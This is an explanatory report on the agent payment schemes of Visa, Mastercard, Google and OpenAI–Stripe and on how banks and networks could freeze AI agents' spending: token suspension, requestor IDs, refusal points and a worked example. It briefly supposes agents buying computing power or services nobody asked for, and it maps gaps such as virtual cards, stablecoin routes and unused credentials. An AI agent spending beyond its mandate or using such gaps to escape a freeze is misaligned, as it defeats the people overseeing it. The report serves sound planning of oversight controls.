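# Agentic payment protocols as a means of freezing AI agent spending

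## How card payments work and what the 2025 agent schemes added

Agentic payment protocols let AI agents (software that carries out tasks such as finding and buying a product) pay on a person's behalf. Mastercard, Visa and Google each launched one in 2025, and OpenAI launched another with the payments company Stripe. The agent holds a credential made for agents, such as a substitute card number or a signed statement of what the person has allowed, so it does not need the person's actual card number.

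The companies offered these schemes to make shopping by agent secure, but the schemes may also be useful in an emergency, such as when a widely used agent malfunctions or a criminal takes control of it. If agents' payments carry their own credentials, someone could in principle refuse those payments while people keep using the same cards themselves. Whether this would work depends on at what stage a payment can be refused and who can refuse it.

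### An $80 purchase, step by step

Suppose a woman buys running shoes for $80 from an online shop and types in her credit card number herself. Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) lists the parties: the cardholder, the merchant (the shop), the issuer (the bank that gave her the card) and the acquirer (the bank that serves the shop). Visa or Mastercard runs the payment network that connects the two banks. Neither company is a bank or lends her the $80. Many shops also use a processor, which the trade publication Payments Dive describes as connecting a business to its acquirer and to the customer's bank.

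When she presses "buy", a request for authorisation sets off towards her bank. It carries at least the card number, the expiry date and the amount, according to the payments company Increase. The fullest public account of what happens next comes from Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, who wrote up a briefing that Mastercard officials gave to Federal Reserve analysts. Each party on the route can turn the request back:

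1. The merchant can decline the order, and its web firewall or fraud software can block the customer before any payment message exists.
2. The processor can reject the request on its own fraud checks.
3. The acquirer can refuse to pass it on. It also has a blunter power. Mastercard prefers not to contract with shops directly, so the acquirer sponsors the shop into the network, and a shop that loses its sponsor cannot take the cards at all.
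4. The network can apply controls of its own as it carries the message from one bank to the other.
5. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that $80 of credit remains. Then it approves or declines.

The shop receives the answer within seconds. In 2012, Mastercard put its network's share of that time at an average of 130 milliseconds.

The shop now has approval for the payment but hasn't received the money. It stores the approval in a batch with the day's others and sends the batch to its acquirer, typically at least once a day. The acquirer submits the records to the network, which sorts them by issuing bank and sends each bank its list. This exchange of records is called clearing, and it gives the issuer the information it needs to post the $80 to her account. The last step is settlement, in which the network calculates what each issuer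 owes and what each acquirer should receive, and the banks pay. In the United States, settlement generally happens from Monday to Friday.

Under Mastercard's rules, as Herbst-Murphy reports them, an issuer must honour an authorised purchase at clearing if the shop and the acquirer submit it within the time limits, and must honour even a late one if the account is still open and in good standing. So the bank's chance to refuse the $80 ordinarily ends at authorisation. The shop can still cancel the order and keep the shoes, and the customer can dispute the charge later. But a stop ordered at noon on Friday does not block a purchase the bank approved at 11:59, even if the money does not move until Monday. American purchases with a PIN have no gap between authorisation and clearing, because both travel in one message.

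None of these refusal points separates agents from people very well. The shop is best placed to do so, since its firewall may detect that the visitor is an automated browser. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some websites may also block agent purchases unintentionally. The banks have less information. If an agent had typed the woman's card number into the same form, her issuer would have received much the same request. The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* reports that in October 2026 Mastercard was starting US tests of a score for how likely it is that an AI agent initiated a transaction. Banks would have little use for this score if every payment message already showed whether an agent had initiated the transaction.

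### Network tokens

The card industry could tell one use of a card from another well before anyone built shopping agents. It did this with network tokens, which are substitutes for a card number that are valid only in a defined setting. In the version that OpenAI adopted for its agents in November 2026, the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and purchases are charged to the real card. An ordinary checkout page can accept it. Contactless phone payments and cards saved with online shops already use network tokens, as Mastercard (2025) noted when it launched its agent scheme.

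If the $80 purchase uses a token, the shop sends the substitute number down the usual route. The network looks up which card the token stands for, checks that the use fits the token's limits, and passes the request to the real card's issuer. The link between token and card is an entry in a database called a token vault. One card can have several entries at once, such as one for the owner's phone, one for a shop where she buys often, and one for an agent.

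Cancelling a token disables one of those entries, so a request that carries the cancelled number fails because it no longer leads to any account. The number printed on the card and the entries for the phone and the shop are unchanged, so the woman can pay for lunch a minute later. Cancelling the card itself would stop her payments everywhere until the bank gave her a new number.

Virtual card numbers are easily confused with network tokens. They are extra card numbers, often good for one purchase, that a bank or payments firm creates without using the network's token system. Mastercard's management told analysts in late 2026 that it does not support one-time virtual numbers as a solution for agents and regards them as a choice that processors make for the time being, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard has a commercial interest in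 saying so. The distinction matters to planners because an order to disable every agent token would presumably miss an agent paying with a virtual number.

### The four schemes of 2025

| Launch date | Scheme | Author | What the agent holds | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | An Agentic Token, a network token for agent purchases | Mastercard |
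| 30 April 2025 | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa | A network token bound to one agent | Visa |
| 16 September 2025 | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Mandates: signed statements of what the agent may buy or pay | The user signs, or the agent signs within limits the user has set |
| 29 September 2025 | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | A Shared Payment Token, good for one seller and one cart total | Stripe |

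Mastercard and Visa added their agent schemes to payment networks that already move money. Mastercard requires agents to register before they can pay. In *Find and Buy with AI* (2025), Visa promised that consumers could set spending limits and that it would receive real-time signals about agents' purchases, which would let it apply controls to them. On its developer pages, Visa describes a further check but cautions that the product is still in development. Visa compares the shop's authorisation request with the credential the agent asked for, and that in turn with the user's original instruction. In the running example, a request for $120, or one from a different shop, would not match. The mismatch would give the network a reason to refuse that it does not have when a person types in a card number.

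Google's protocol and the OpenAI–Stripe protocol are standards for the messages that an agent, a shop and a payment company send one another. The money moves over a separate system. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) states that the shop accepts or declines the order and takes payment through its existing provider. A shop that does not use Stripe can still take part, through either Stripe's token or the protocol's own specification for delegated payments. If the customer pays by card, the purchase still passes through an acquirer, a network and an issuer, any of which can refuse it.

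AP2 places even fewer limits on how the money moves. Weiss (2025) reported at the launch, in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins*, that the code was open source and that the design had room for stablecoins, which are digital currencies pegged to ordinary money. According to the project's site, AP2, the first version supports cards, and bank transfers and digital currencies are on the roadmap. The site already offers sample code for an agent that pays through x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments. Such a payment need not involve a card issuer, so it may lack the last and best-informed party that could refuse the $80 purchase.

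Google has also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the passkeys that replace passwords. In April 2026 the Alliance announced that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would develop the protocol further (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The two companies therefore help to write the standard, but they cannot switch it off, because anyone can run the published code. Only a party that handles a particular payment can refuse it.

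The four schemes overlap, and the boundaries between them have moved since 2025. In April 2026, Visa announced a connection service meant to work with any network or protocol (Visa, 2026). OpenAI has changed course twice. The first product built on its protocol was Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that the feature had lacked flexibility, let merchants use their own checkouts, and refocused the protocol on helping people find products (*Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The payment network issues the token once the user has approved a purchase (The Paypers, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*).

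That last change makes a stop at the network look more feasible than it did in 2025, because the agents of one very large provider now get their credentials directly from the networks. The scale is still small. The wallet is open only to US subscribers on the Pro plan, and in November 2026 Visa was still recruiting shops, processors and acquirers to test agent payments, with some 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. The wallet also brings in a third network, American Express, which an order addressed only to Visa and Mastercard would not cover. American Express calls itself a closed-loop network, a type in which the processor and the card issuer are the same company, according to Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work*.

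### What a freeze is and how to judge one

A freeze is a temporary block on new payments from a defined set of AI agents while other payments continue. The set might be a single agent, every agent from one company, or all agents that a network can identify. A freeze covers only new payments because, under the clearing rules, purchases that issuers have already approved will go through.

Four tests separate a good freeze from a bad one.

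- Speed is the time from the order to the last payment accepted. The clock stops at the last authorisation, whatever the date of settlement. If the order comes at noon and an issuer approves the last agent payment at 12:40, the freeze took forty minutes.
- Selectivity concerns whose payments stop. A freeze that also blocks the cardholder's own purchases has failed on this test, however fast it was.
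- Coverage is the share of agent spending that the freeze reaches.
- Reversibility is how readily payments resume afterwards. A token that the network has only paused could work again at once. A deleted one would have to be set up afresh, and for Visa's scheme that includes confirming the cardholder's identity with her bank. Repeating this for millions of people would take a while.

There is a trade-off between selectivity and coverage. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 card payments of $80 each, agents make 50, 30 with agent tokens and 20 with plain card numbers. Refusing all agent tokens stops 30 of the 50 agent payments, a coverage of 60 per cent, without stopping any purchases by people. Refusing every card payment raises coverage to 100 per cent but also stops 950 purchases by people. As a middle option, banks could guess which payments are automated and decline those. That would stop some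 of the remaining 20 agent payments, but also some purchases by people whose shopping looks automated.

Halting all card payments would be very disruptive. Visa alone handles more than 630 million transactions a day, according to Retail Insider's *Visa Unveils Intelligent Commerce Platform to Power AI Payments*, or roughly 26 million an hour. A great many of those are for food, fuel and medicine. An official whose only option was to halt them all would need to be nearly certain of the danger before acting, and in a fast-moving emergency that certainty tends to come late. With the power to halt agents' payments alone, the official could act earlier and on weaker evidence, because a false alarm would do much less harm. People who had left the weekly shopping to an agent would still have to do it themselves.

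An official might want to freeze agents' payments if an intruder took over the systems of a company that runs agents for millions of users, if a faulty update made those agents buy the wrong things, or if agents spent money on computing power or services that nobody asked them to buy. If the company can quickly switch its agents off, a freeze adds little. It matters when the company has lost control of the agents or will not cooperate, because banks and networks can refuse a payment without the company's help.

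A freeze is also more useful when people are less involved in each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check such as a face scan or fingerprint for every purchase, so a runaway agent would have to get its owner to approve each item. The companies plan to loosen this requirement, and OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or time. Google's second version of AP2 already allows payments with no human present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys scarce tickets the moment they go on sale. An agent with such permission could repeat a mistake until it reached its spending limit or somebody noticed, and the same fault could affect many other people's agents at the same time.

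## How Visa and Mastercard give an agent its own payment credential

To refuse payments only from one company's agents, a network must know which tokens belong to that company. Visa and Mastercard collect this information when the company registers, when a customer adds a card, and when the agent asks to pay. How narrowly they could target a freeze depends on what they record at each stage.

### Visa's sequence, step by step

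Visa publishes a guide for companies that want to connect their agents to its network. Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, publishes the *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) for businesses that connect through Cybersource. This second guide describes purchase instructions in more detail. Together, the guides cover seven steps.

| Step | On record about the user | On record about the agent and its company |
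|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration of the token requestor | Nothing | Legal name, website, city, country, contact email, and a tax number or a link to an acquirer; the type AI_AGENT |
| 2. Visa Agent Registry Service | Nothing | What Visa needs to check the agent's signatures |
| 3. Card enrolment | Card number, security code, billing address | The company that submitted the card |
| 4. Token provisioning | A token that stands for the card | The agent that may use the token |
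| 5. Passkey and device binding | An identifier and a passkey for the phone or computer | Nothing new |
| 6. Purchase instruction | Spending cap, expiry time, description of the purchase, device details, how and when the user proved her identity | Name of the application |
| 7. Credential retrieval | Amount, currency, and the shop's name, country and web address | The agent's signature; for companies behind an enabler, a relationship ID |

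The AI_AGENT label in step 1 could be very useful in an emergency because it distinguishes agent companies from the phone wallets and online shops that use network tokens for purchases people make themselves. Visa could in principle use it to list every company whose tokens serve agents. An agent enabler, which connects other companies' agents to Visa, has to enter the label when it registers one of those companies. A company that connects directly gets its Token Requestor ID from Visa, which presumably applies the same label. The label is attached to the company's registration rather than to individual purchases, so if a company used one registration both for its agents and for a checkout that people operate themselves, the label would cover both.

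The stated purpose of the Visa Agent Registry Service is to check an agent's digital signature, along with merchants' encryption keys, when the agent asks for a payment credential. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, so a thief who knew only a company's Token Requestor ID could not pose as its agent. If a thief broke into the company and copied the key, the thief could pose as the agent, but the registry should still help because Visa would know which key to stop accepting.

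Each company starts in a sandbox with test data, then moves to a certification environment and finally to live payments, and Visa has to approve every move. Connecting to the sandbox alone takes about ten business days, so a company that Visa had removed would struggle to return quickly under a new name.

The user first takes part in step 3. If the woman from the earlier example wants an agent to buy her running shoes, she adds her credit card to the agent's app, which sends the details to Visa and requests a token. The app then keeps a reference to the token and doesn't need to store the card number or the token's 16 digits. Visa binds the token to that agent, so if she also signs up with another company's agent, she should have two tokens for the same card.

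Next, the app checks whether her phone already has a passkey for this token. If it doesn't, her bank can approve the phone, decline it or ask for more proof. That proof can be a code sent by text or email, a confirmation in the bank's app, or a phone call. Once the bank approves the phone, she creates the passkey. If this fails, the agent's company cannot send purchase instructions for her unless Visa has approved its service to run without passkeys. A company whose agents buy things while their owners are asleep has an obvious reason to want this exception.

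She now asks for running shoes for up to $100. The agent sends this to Cybersource as a purchase instruction and receives an instruction ID, which it must include in every later request. It can attach her original words, but Cybersource does not require them. She picks an $80 pair, and the agent requests a credential for that shop and amount. Cybersource's developer reference describes the credential as a signed package of encrypted payment data that the shop's processor uses to complete the purchase. According to Visa's outline, the agent can deliver the credential through the shop's guest checkout, a web form or a direct connection. Finally, the agent reports the outcome of the purchase.

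In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*, Rubail Birwadker, Visa's head of growth, describes a chain that links a verified customer to an agent, and the agent to a credential with limits on its use. He calls the purpose of this "know your agent".

Visa could stop new purchases at step 7 by refusing to issue credentials, but some agents might already hold unused ones. In Cybersource's sample request, the agent asks for payment data valid for 10,080 minutes, or seven days. Sample values often differ from live ones, so the real period may be much shorter. Unless it is very short, the network would also have to refuse those credentials at authorisation.

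### Agent providers and agent enablers

Visa lets companies connect in two ways. In the first, an agent provider (the company that offers the agent to users) holds its own Token Requestor ID and deals with Visa directly. If its agents malfunction, the ID identifies all of them and no other company's agents. Visa recommends this option for a company that has a single branded agent and can manage its own tokens and passkeys.

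Other providers connect through an agent enabler, which holds the Token Requestor ID. These providers have no Token Requestor ID of their own, so the enabler distinguishes them by including a relationship ID in every call it makes to Visa's agent platform.

Visa's guide treats a provider registered by an enabler as a token requestor, but its comparison of the two models gives such a provider no Token Requestor ID. The most likely reading is that Visa keeps a record of each provider by name, while the tokens run under the enabler's ID.

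Suppose an enabler serves 40 providers, and an intruder takes over one of them. Blocking the enabler's Token Requestor ID would stop all 40, while blocking the relationship ID would stop only the compromised provider. But only a party that can see the relationship ID can block it. Visa can see it because the enabler sends it, but a bank may not be able to. Cybersource's sample of the data returned with a token includes the token number, its expiry date, a security code for the transaction and the token requestor's ID, but no relationship ID. If the authorisation request carries nothing more, the woman's bank could recognise the enabler but not the provider behind it.

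The enabler keeps its own records, so if it cooperates, it could identify the right provider even if the banks could not. Juspay, a payments company and an enabler on Visa's platform, has each AI agent enrol cards under a separate merchant ID, according to its *VIC Enroll Card*. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* describes a similar service, in which a developer creates an entry for the agent before enrolling any card.

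Neither model does much to distinguish agents within one company. A provider might run both a shopping agent and a travel agent, or send a faulty update to a tenth of its users. Visa could identify the whole company by its ID, or a single customer's agent by its token, but it couldn't tell which agents had received the faulty update. A company can register several profiles, each with its own name and application ID, so it could separate its travel agent from its shopping agent by giving each its own profile. To identify the agents with the faulty update, Visa would need a list of affected customers from the company, which may itself have lost control.

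### Mastercard's Agentic Tokens

Like Visa's scheme, Mastercard's Agent Pay uses a registered agent, a token made for that agent and limits that the customer chooses. Mastercard promises on its product page that only registered agents can transact and that network tokens make them traceable. The promise can apply only to payments within Agent Pay, because an unregistered agent can still type a card number into a checkout form.

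Mastercard did not explain in its launch announcement what a company must submit to register, how the verification works, or whether a registration covers a company, a product or an individual agent. The last omission is the most serious for a freeze. If every product has its own entry, Mastercard could stop a company's travel agent and leave its shopping agent running. If the entry covers the company, Mastercard would face the same difficulty as Visa.

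Two Mastercard executives give the most specific account of the token. In *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, Fourez and Haymond (2025) explain that Mastercard ties every transaction to a specific, authorised interaction, so that the customer can see which agent acted and where it bought the goods. To show this, Mastercard must be able to connect the agent, the customer's card and the shop. The executives do not list the token's data fields or say how long a token lasts.

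An Agentic Token can also work on an ordinary checkout page. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes a version called a Dynamic Token Verification Code, which fits the usual card fields, so a shop can accept it without new payment software. Mastercard also uses Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard under which automated visitors sign their web requests, so that the shop can recognise the agent when it arrives at the website, before checkout. The company that delivers the shop's web pages can check the signature, so the shop doesn't have to write any code. In its developer guide, Mastercard advises merchants to test that this check works and that their site can read a token identifying the customer.

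These documents give better information about what the shop learns than about what the bank learns. At the launch, Mastercard promised that everyone involved, including card-issuing banks, would be able to recognise agents' transactions. In *Mastercard x Checkout*, an article from the payment company Checkout.com, a Mastercard executive adds that agent payments will contain extra contextual data. Neither source specifies which data reach the bank. Any bank could refuse a single agent's payments if the authorisation request names the agent. If the request shows only that some agent is paying, a bank would have to refuse all agents or none, and only Mastercard could single one out.

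The organisation requesting a token may also work for the shop. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* reports that Fiserv, a large payment processor, will request network tokens on behalf of merchants as part of its work on Agent Pay. Shops use such tokens for customers' saved cards. If an agent paid with one of them, the requestor's ID would identify Fiserv, and blocking that ID would also stop payments by people who had only saved a card with the same shops.

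### Which limits users can set, and who enforces them

Cybersource requires every purchase instruction to include a maximum amount and an expiry time. A preferred shop, a quantity and a schedule for repeat purchases are optional, so an instruction can leave the agent free to choose any shop until the deadline. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, an interview from the April 2025 launch, Visa's Mark Nelsen described a system in which users could also restrict the categories of merchant or ask to approve purchases as they happen.

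Visa enforces these limits itself. Nelsen explained that Visa verifies the user's instruction, loads it into VisaNet, its processing network, and passes a transaction to the issuing bank only if everything matches. If the agent tried to buy $120 shoes on a $100 instruction, Visa should refuse the credential, and VisaNet should decline the charge if a shop later asked for more than the credential allowed. The bank then makes its own decision. This is much safer than relying on the agent to obey a budget, because a faulty agent has no control over the later checks.

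The amount and the deadline can be checked by simple comparison. The shop is harder to check, because the agent gives Visa one set of identifiers for it and the acquirer sends another in the authorisation request. Visa acknowledges on its developer pages that someone must provide a way to link the two. The goods are harder still, because the instruction describes them in words and an authorisation request need not list them. The agent can list products when it asks for the credential, but then Visa is relying on the agent's own account. If a shop sold both shoes and kettles, an agent could buy an $80 kettle there instead of the shoes and pass every automatic check.

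In Cybersource's guide, the cap applies to each instruction rather than to the agent's total spending, so an agent with ten open instructions of $100 each could spend $1,000. The user has to verify her identity for each instruction, which limits how fast the agent can add them. She also has to verify it if the agent changes an instruction, and Cybersource can hold the change until she responds. The agent should therefore be unable to raise its own limit without her noticing.

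The same safeguard makes cancelling instructions a clumsy way to freeze spending. The agent cancels them one at a time, and Cybersource may again wait for the user to confirm. Cancelling works only before the agent has used the credential. It suits a customer who has changed her mind about a purchase, but in an emergency involving a million customers, the network would need to act on the tokens or on the company's registration.

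Mastercard has published less about limits. Fourez and Haymond promise that an agent will always act within the permissions and limits its user defines, even for recurring payments. They don't specify whether those limits cover amounts, shops or dates, or who would decline a payment that broke them. They also mention working with the FIDO Alliance on a standard record of the amount, merchant and product that a shopper has approved. Such a record could help with the kettle if someone compares it with what the shop sold.

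### What is live in late 2026

Both networks have live services, but few people can use them through a major agent because ChatGPT Wallet is still limited to American Pro subscribers.

By the end of September 2025, according to Fourez and Haymond, Mastercard had enabled Citi and US Bank cardholders for Agent Pay. It planned to add all other US Mastercard holders by mid-November 2025 and cardholders elsewhere soon afterwards. Mastercard expected these customers to shop through companies such as PayOS, Firmly.AI and Basis Theory as those companies went live. Enabling a card only makes it possible for an agent to use it. Fourez and Haymond wrote that Agentic Tokens would first work on OpenAI's platform through Instant Checkout, but OpenAI moved away from that feature in March 2026.

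Visa has a live system for companies it has approved, but much of its programme is still in testing. At the launch, PYMNTS reported that developer connections were live for partners including Anthropic, Microsoft and Samsung, and expected pilots within months. Cybersource released its version as a pilot in September 2025 and still warned in its December revision that the passkey service might contain bugs or unfinished work. Visa also describes two of its developer tools, an MCP Server and an Acceptance Agent Toolkit, as pilots. It was still recruiting companies for tests in November 2026.

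In April 2026, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a connection service for payments on any card network. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* lists Amazon's cloud business AWS among the pilot partners and reports that Visa expected wider availability during 2026. If many agents came to depend on the service, Visa could refuse to start a purchase even on a Mastercard, although an agent with another route to Mastercard's network could still make the purchase.

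## Stopping one card, one agent or one developer at the network

A bank can already stop one customer's AI agent by suspending the agent's token, which leaves the underlying card active. Stopping every agent from one company is harder, because the commands that Visa and Mastercard describe for banks and developers work on single tokens, single cards or small batches. For anything larger, the network would probably have to apply its own rule.

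### Active, suspended and deleted tokens

Both networks build their tokens on a framework from EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body. EMVCo issued version 2.0 of the framework in 2017, according to *Evolution of payment tokenization*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper. These tokens are used all the way from the shop to the issuer (EMVCo, 2024). Some shops and acquirers also use a different kind of token between themselves, but it typically doesn't cross the network, so the network can't use it to refuse a payment.

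Mastercard's interface for banks gives every token one of four states: unmapped, active, suspended or deleted. A new token is unmapped until Mastercard has linked it to a card. An active token can be used to pay. Mastercard declines every authorisation request that uses a suspended or deleted token. A suspended token can become active again, but a customer whose token is deleted would need a new one. Visa's system works similarly. StraitsX's *Token Lifecycle*, a guide to tokens for Visa cards, adds that a suspended token's data stays in the app or with the shop, ready for use again at any time.

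Suspension is therefore the right command for a freeze, since the bank can reverse it without asking the customer to do anything.

### Who can change a token's state

Visa lets issuers activate, suspend, resume and delete tokens. Mastercard has one interface for banks and their processors and separate ones for wallet companies and merchants. An agent provider is usually a token requestor, so it can act on its own tokens but cannot use the banks' commands.

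Under Mastercard's rules, several parties can suspend the same token, and each can lift only its own suspension. Suppose an agent starts buying the wrong things, and both the woman's bank and the agent's provider suspend her token. If the provider lifts its suspension the next day, the token still won't work until the bank does the same. This is useful in an emergency because an intruder who controlled the provider's systems could not lift the bank's suspension.

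Mastercard lists the issuer, the token requestor, the cardholder and two services that check mobile PINs as the parties that can suspend a token. Only the issuer and the requestor can suspend card-on-file tokens, the type that online shops store. Mastercard does not list itself. It runs the system and can presumably disable any token in it, but it does not describe how it would record such a suspension or whether a bank could reverse it.

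Agent providers may have the more serious problem of being able to delete their tokens in an emergency but not pause them. Mastercard's *Getting Started*, a guide for token requestors, makes the delete command mandatory but the suspend and unsuspend commands optional. A provider that built only what Mastercard requires would have to enrol every customer again after deleting its tokens, which is a strong reason to hesitate. Mastercard could fix this easily by requiring every agent provider to support suspension.

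It is less clear whether a company can suspend its Visa tokens. J.P. Morgan's *Token lifecycle*, a guide for merchants, states that Visa does not allow merchants to suspend tokens. Gr4vy, which also manages tokens for merchants, offers a suspend command, but only for Visa cards. The two companies may have different arrangements with Visa, or one guide may be out of date, so a provider should test the command before it needs it.

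A bank can also change the status of the whole card. If the bank uses Mastercard as its processor, the system then automatically changes the status of every token linked to that card, according to Mastercard's *Change a Token Status*. That suits a stolen card, but it is a poor way to stop an agent because it would also stop the customer from paying by phone.

### Four levels of a freeze

The table shows who could stop what. "Documented" means a network has published the command or contract term. "Inferred" means the network has the information it would need for a block, but its guides for banks and developers do not describe one.

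| Level | Who can act | Action | Who else is affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | The customer's bank or the token requestor | Suspend the token | Shops that charge subscriptions to the same token | Documented |
| All tokens of one agent provider | The provider | Suspend its own tokens in batches | Customers whose agents work properly | Documented for Mastercard |
| All tokens of one agent provider | Visa or another network | Ask the provider to delete its tokens | The same customers, who must enrol again | Documented for some Visa clients |
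| All tokens of one agent provider | The network | Refuse the provider's Token Requestor ID | The same customers, and people who use a checkout under the same ID | Inferred |
| All agents behind one enabler | The network | Refuse the enabler's Token Requestor ID | Customers of every other provider behind the enabler | Inferred |
| All tokens whose requestor is an AI agent | Visa | Refuse every requestor with the AI_AGENT label | Customers of every labelled agent company | Inferred |

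The inferred actions look feasible. A network has to look up each token to find the card it stands for, and Mastercard keeps the requestor's ID in the token's record. Comparing that ID with a short list of blocked companies would add little work. Visa already compares agents' purchases with their users' instructions, so it can apply fairly detailed rules in real time. But writing and testing a new rule during an emergency would be risky on a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. A planner should ask Visa and Mastercard whether they already have such a rule and when they last tested it.

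The AI_AGENT label belongs to Visa, so it applies only to Visa tokens. Mastercard's interface for banks sorts tokens into three types: tokens in a phone's secure chip, cloud-based tokens and card-on-file tokens. None is specific to agents, so a bank that looked up a customer's Mastercard tokens would have to recognise the agent by the requestor's ID or name. Mastercard also warns that one company can hold several Token Requestor IDs, so an order to stop a company should list all of them.

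The only published term that lets a network act against all of a company's tokens requires the network to ask the company to delete them. Under the terms of Visa's *Token Management Service*, which stores tokens for businesses, Visa or another network can, at its sole discretion, ask a client to delete any or all of the client's network tokens. The client must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to comply. This would work fairly well with an honest company that had made a mistake, but it would be useless if an intruder controlled the company. Even a cooperative company could not undo the deletions.

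Banks could try to freeze one provider themselves, but Mastercard's commands make this laborious. A bank has to start each search from a card, a token, a device or a similar identifier. It can narrow the results to one requestor, but it cannot ask for all of that requestor's tokens at once. Galileo's *Token Lifecycle Management*, written for card programmes that use its systems, also describes suspending tokens one at a time. OpenWay (2021), which sells card software to banks, reports that Mastercard intends its interface for enquiries about single tokens and not for batch processing, so running a million suspensions through it would go against Mastercard's advice.

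A simpler option is for a bank to decline any authorisation request that carries the provider's ID, if the ID reaches the bank in the payment message. The Boston Fed paper suggests that banks do get information about requestors, since issuers said tokens let them collect more of it. The rule would protect only that bank's customers, so thousands of banks would have to do the same to stop the provider everywhere.

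### Three points at which to refuse

Visa or Mastercard can refuse an agent when a customer adds a card, when the agent asks for a credential to make a purchase, and when the shop asks for authorisation. Refusing at a later step stops more payments.

| Situation when the freeze begins | Refuse new tokens | Refuse credentials | Refuse authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer adds her card afterwards | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
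| An enrolled agent starts a new purchase | Missed | Stopped | Stopped |
| An agent holds an unused credential | Missed | Missed | Stopped |
| A shop charges for an existing subscription | Missed | Probably missed | Stopped |
| A shop collects a payment the bank has approved | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Refusing to provision new tokens keeps the problem from growing but leaves every enrolled customer exposed. Visa lets issuing banks approve or decline a new token, ask the customer for more proof, and identify which token requestors they authorise. However, Visa passes the request to the bank only in some cases. According to Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*, its network also checks with the issuer "as necessary". If a bank's approval system fails, Visa can make the decision in the bank's place and notify it. A bank that meant to decline all new agent tokens could therefore find that Visa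 had issued some during an outage. Because of these gaps, it is safer to close enrolment at the network.

Refusing credentials stops enrolled agents from starting new purchases. Visa could reject requests that carry the company's ID or, for a provider behind an enabler, its relationship ID. It may be even simpler for Visa to stop accepting the digital certificate that each company must use to prove its identity every time its systems connect. The company could then neither add cards nor obtain credentials. If the company were an enabler, every provider that shares its connection would also be cut off. This use of certificates is inferred, but cancelling one is a routine task for any company that runs secure connections.

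Mastercard has a comparable step, in which the token requestor asks for the token number and a cryptogram (a code that helps prove the payment is genuine). Mastercard can also mark credential generation as "blocked" for certain cloud-based tokens, which then produce no new cryptograms until the cardholder proves her identity. This status would be very useful for a freeze if Mastercard could set it for all of a company's agents, because unattended agents would stop while purchases with a person present could continue after a fingerprint check. Mastercard doesn't state whether Agentic Tokens have this status or whether anyone can impose it on a whole company.

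Neither method stops an agent that already has a credential, which lasts seven days in Cybersource's sample request. Refusing the payment at authorisation does stop that agent, and it also works if an intruder has copied credentials from the provider's systems.

### Payments already in progress

A freeze at the network does not stop a shop from collecting a payment the bank has already approved. Mastercard keeps a token linked to its card even after the token is deleted, so that it can process the steps that follow authorisation. The shop can still cancel the order, so a provider that knew about a fault could send shops a list of suspect orders. This might save more money in the first hour than the freeze would.

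Some purchases need more than one approval. A hotel may get approval for a deposit when an agent books the room and ask for the rest when the guest arrives. If the network suspends the token in between, it will decline the second request. If the guest has her own card with her, she can pay with that and the harm is small. A shop that seeks a fresh approval for each parcel in a large order would have the same problem.

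Subscriptions are more difficult because customers want many of them to continue. An agent can arrange repeat purchases, and Cybersource's sample instruction is for a weekly purchase. If the shop charges the agent's token each week, suspending the token stops those charges as well as the agent's new purchases. A customer whose agent signed her up for a phone contract could miss a payment.

When a bank deletes a Mastercard token, it can choose to remove it only from the customer's app or the token requestor. According to Mastercard, existing subscriptions then continue, but new payments are no longer possible. The option is easy to misread because setting the field "DeleteFromConsumerApp" to "true" keeps the token on Mastercard's system, while "false" deletes it everywhere. Blocking new payments this way depends on the requestor no longer having the token, so an intruder who had copied the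 number might still be able to use it.

Visa's Stop Payment Service lets a bank block card-on-file payments, including subscriptions and instalments. Visa describes it as stopping payments from being authorised, cleared and settled, so it may act on later stages of a payment than a token suspension does. But a bank must enrol each range of card numbers in advance and complete testing and certification, so a bank that had not done this could not switch the service on during an emergency. Visa also reminds banks that blocking a payment does not cancel the customer's debt to the shop. In a freeze lasting weeks, customers would build up unpaid bills, some perhaps with late fees.

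Bank outages create another gap. When an issuer's systems are offline, the network can approve or decline payments on its behalf, which is known as stand-in processing. A freeze held only in the bank's own systems would not apply during the outage unless the network had a copy of the rule. A suspension recorded with the network should still hold, because Mastercard declines all authorisations for a suspended token and mentions no exception for offline banks. This is a good reason to place the freeze at the network, especially if the emergency might also disrupt banks.

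### A provider with 2 million cards

Suppose an intruder has taken control of the agents of a provider with 2 million enrolled cards, each with one token. If the network suspends the tokens one at a time and can manage 1,000 a second, suspending them all takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (These figures are invented.)

The agents keep spending while the network works through the list. If they start at a combined 10 purchases a second, spread evenly over the cards, the rate falls steadily to zero. At an average of 5 purchases a second and $80 each, they spend $800,000 on 10,000 purchases.

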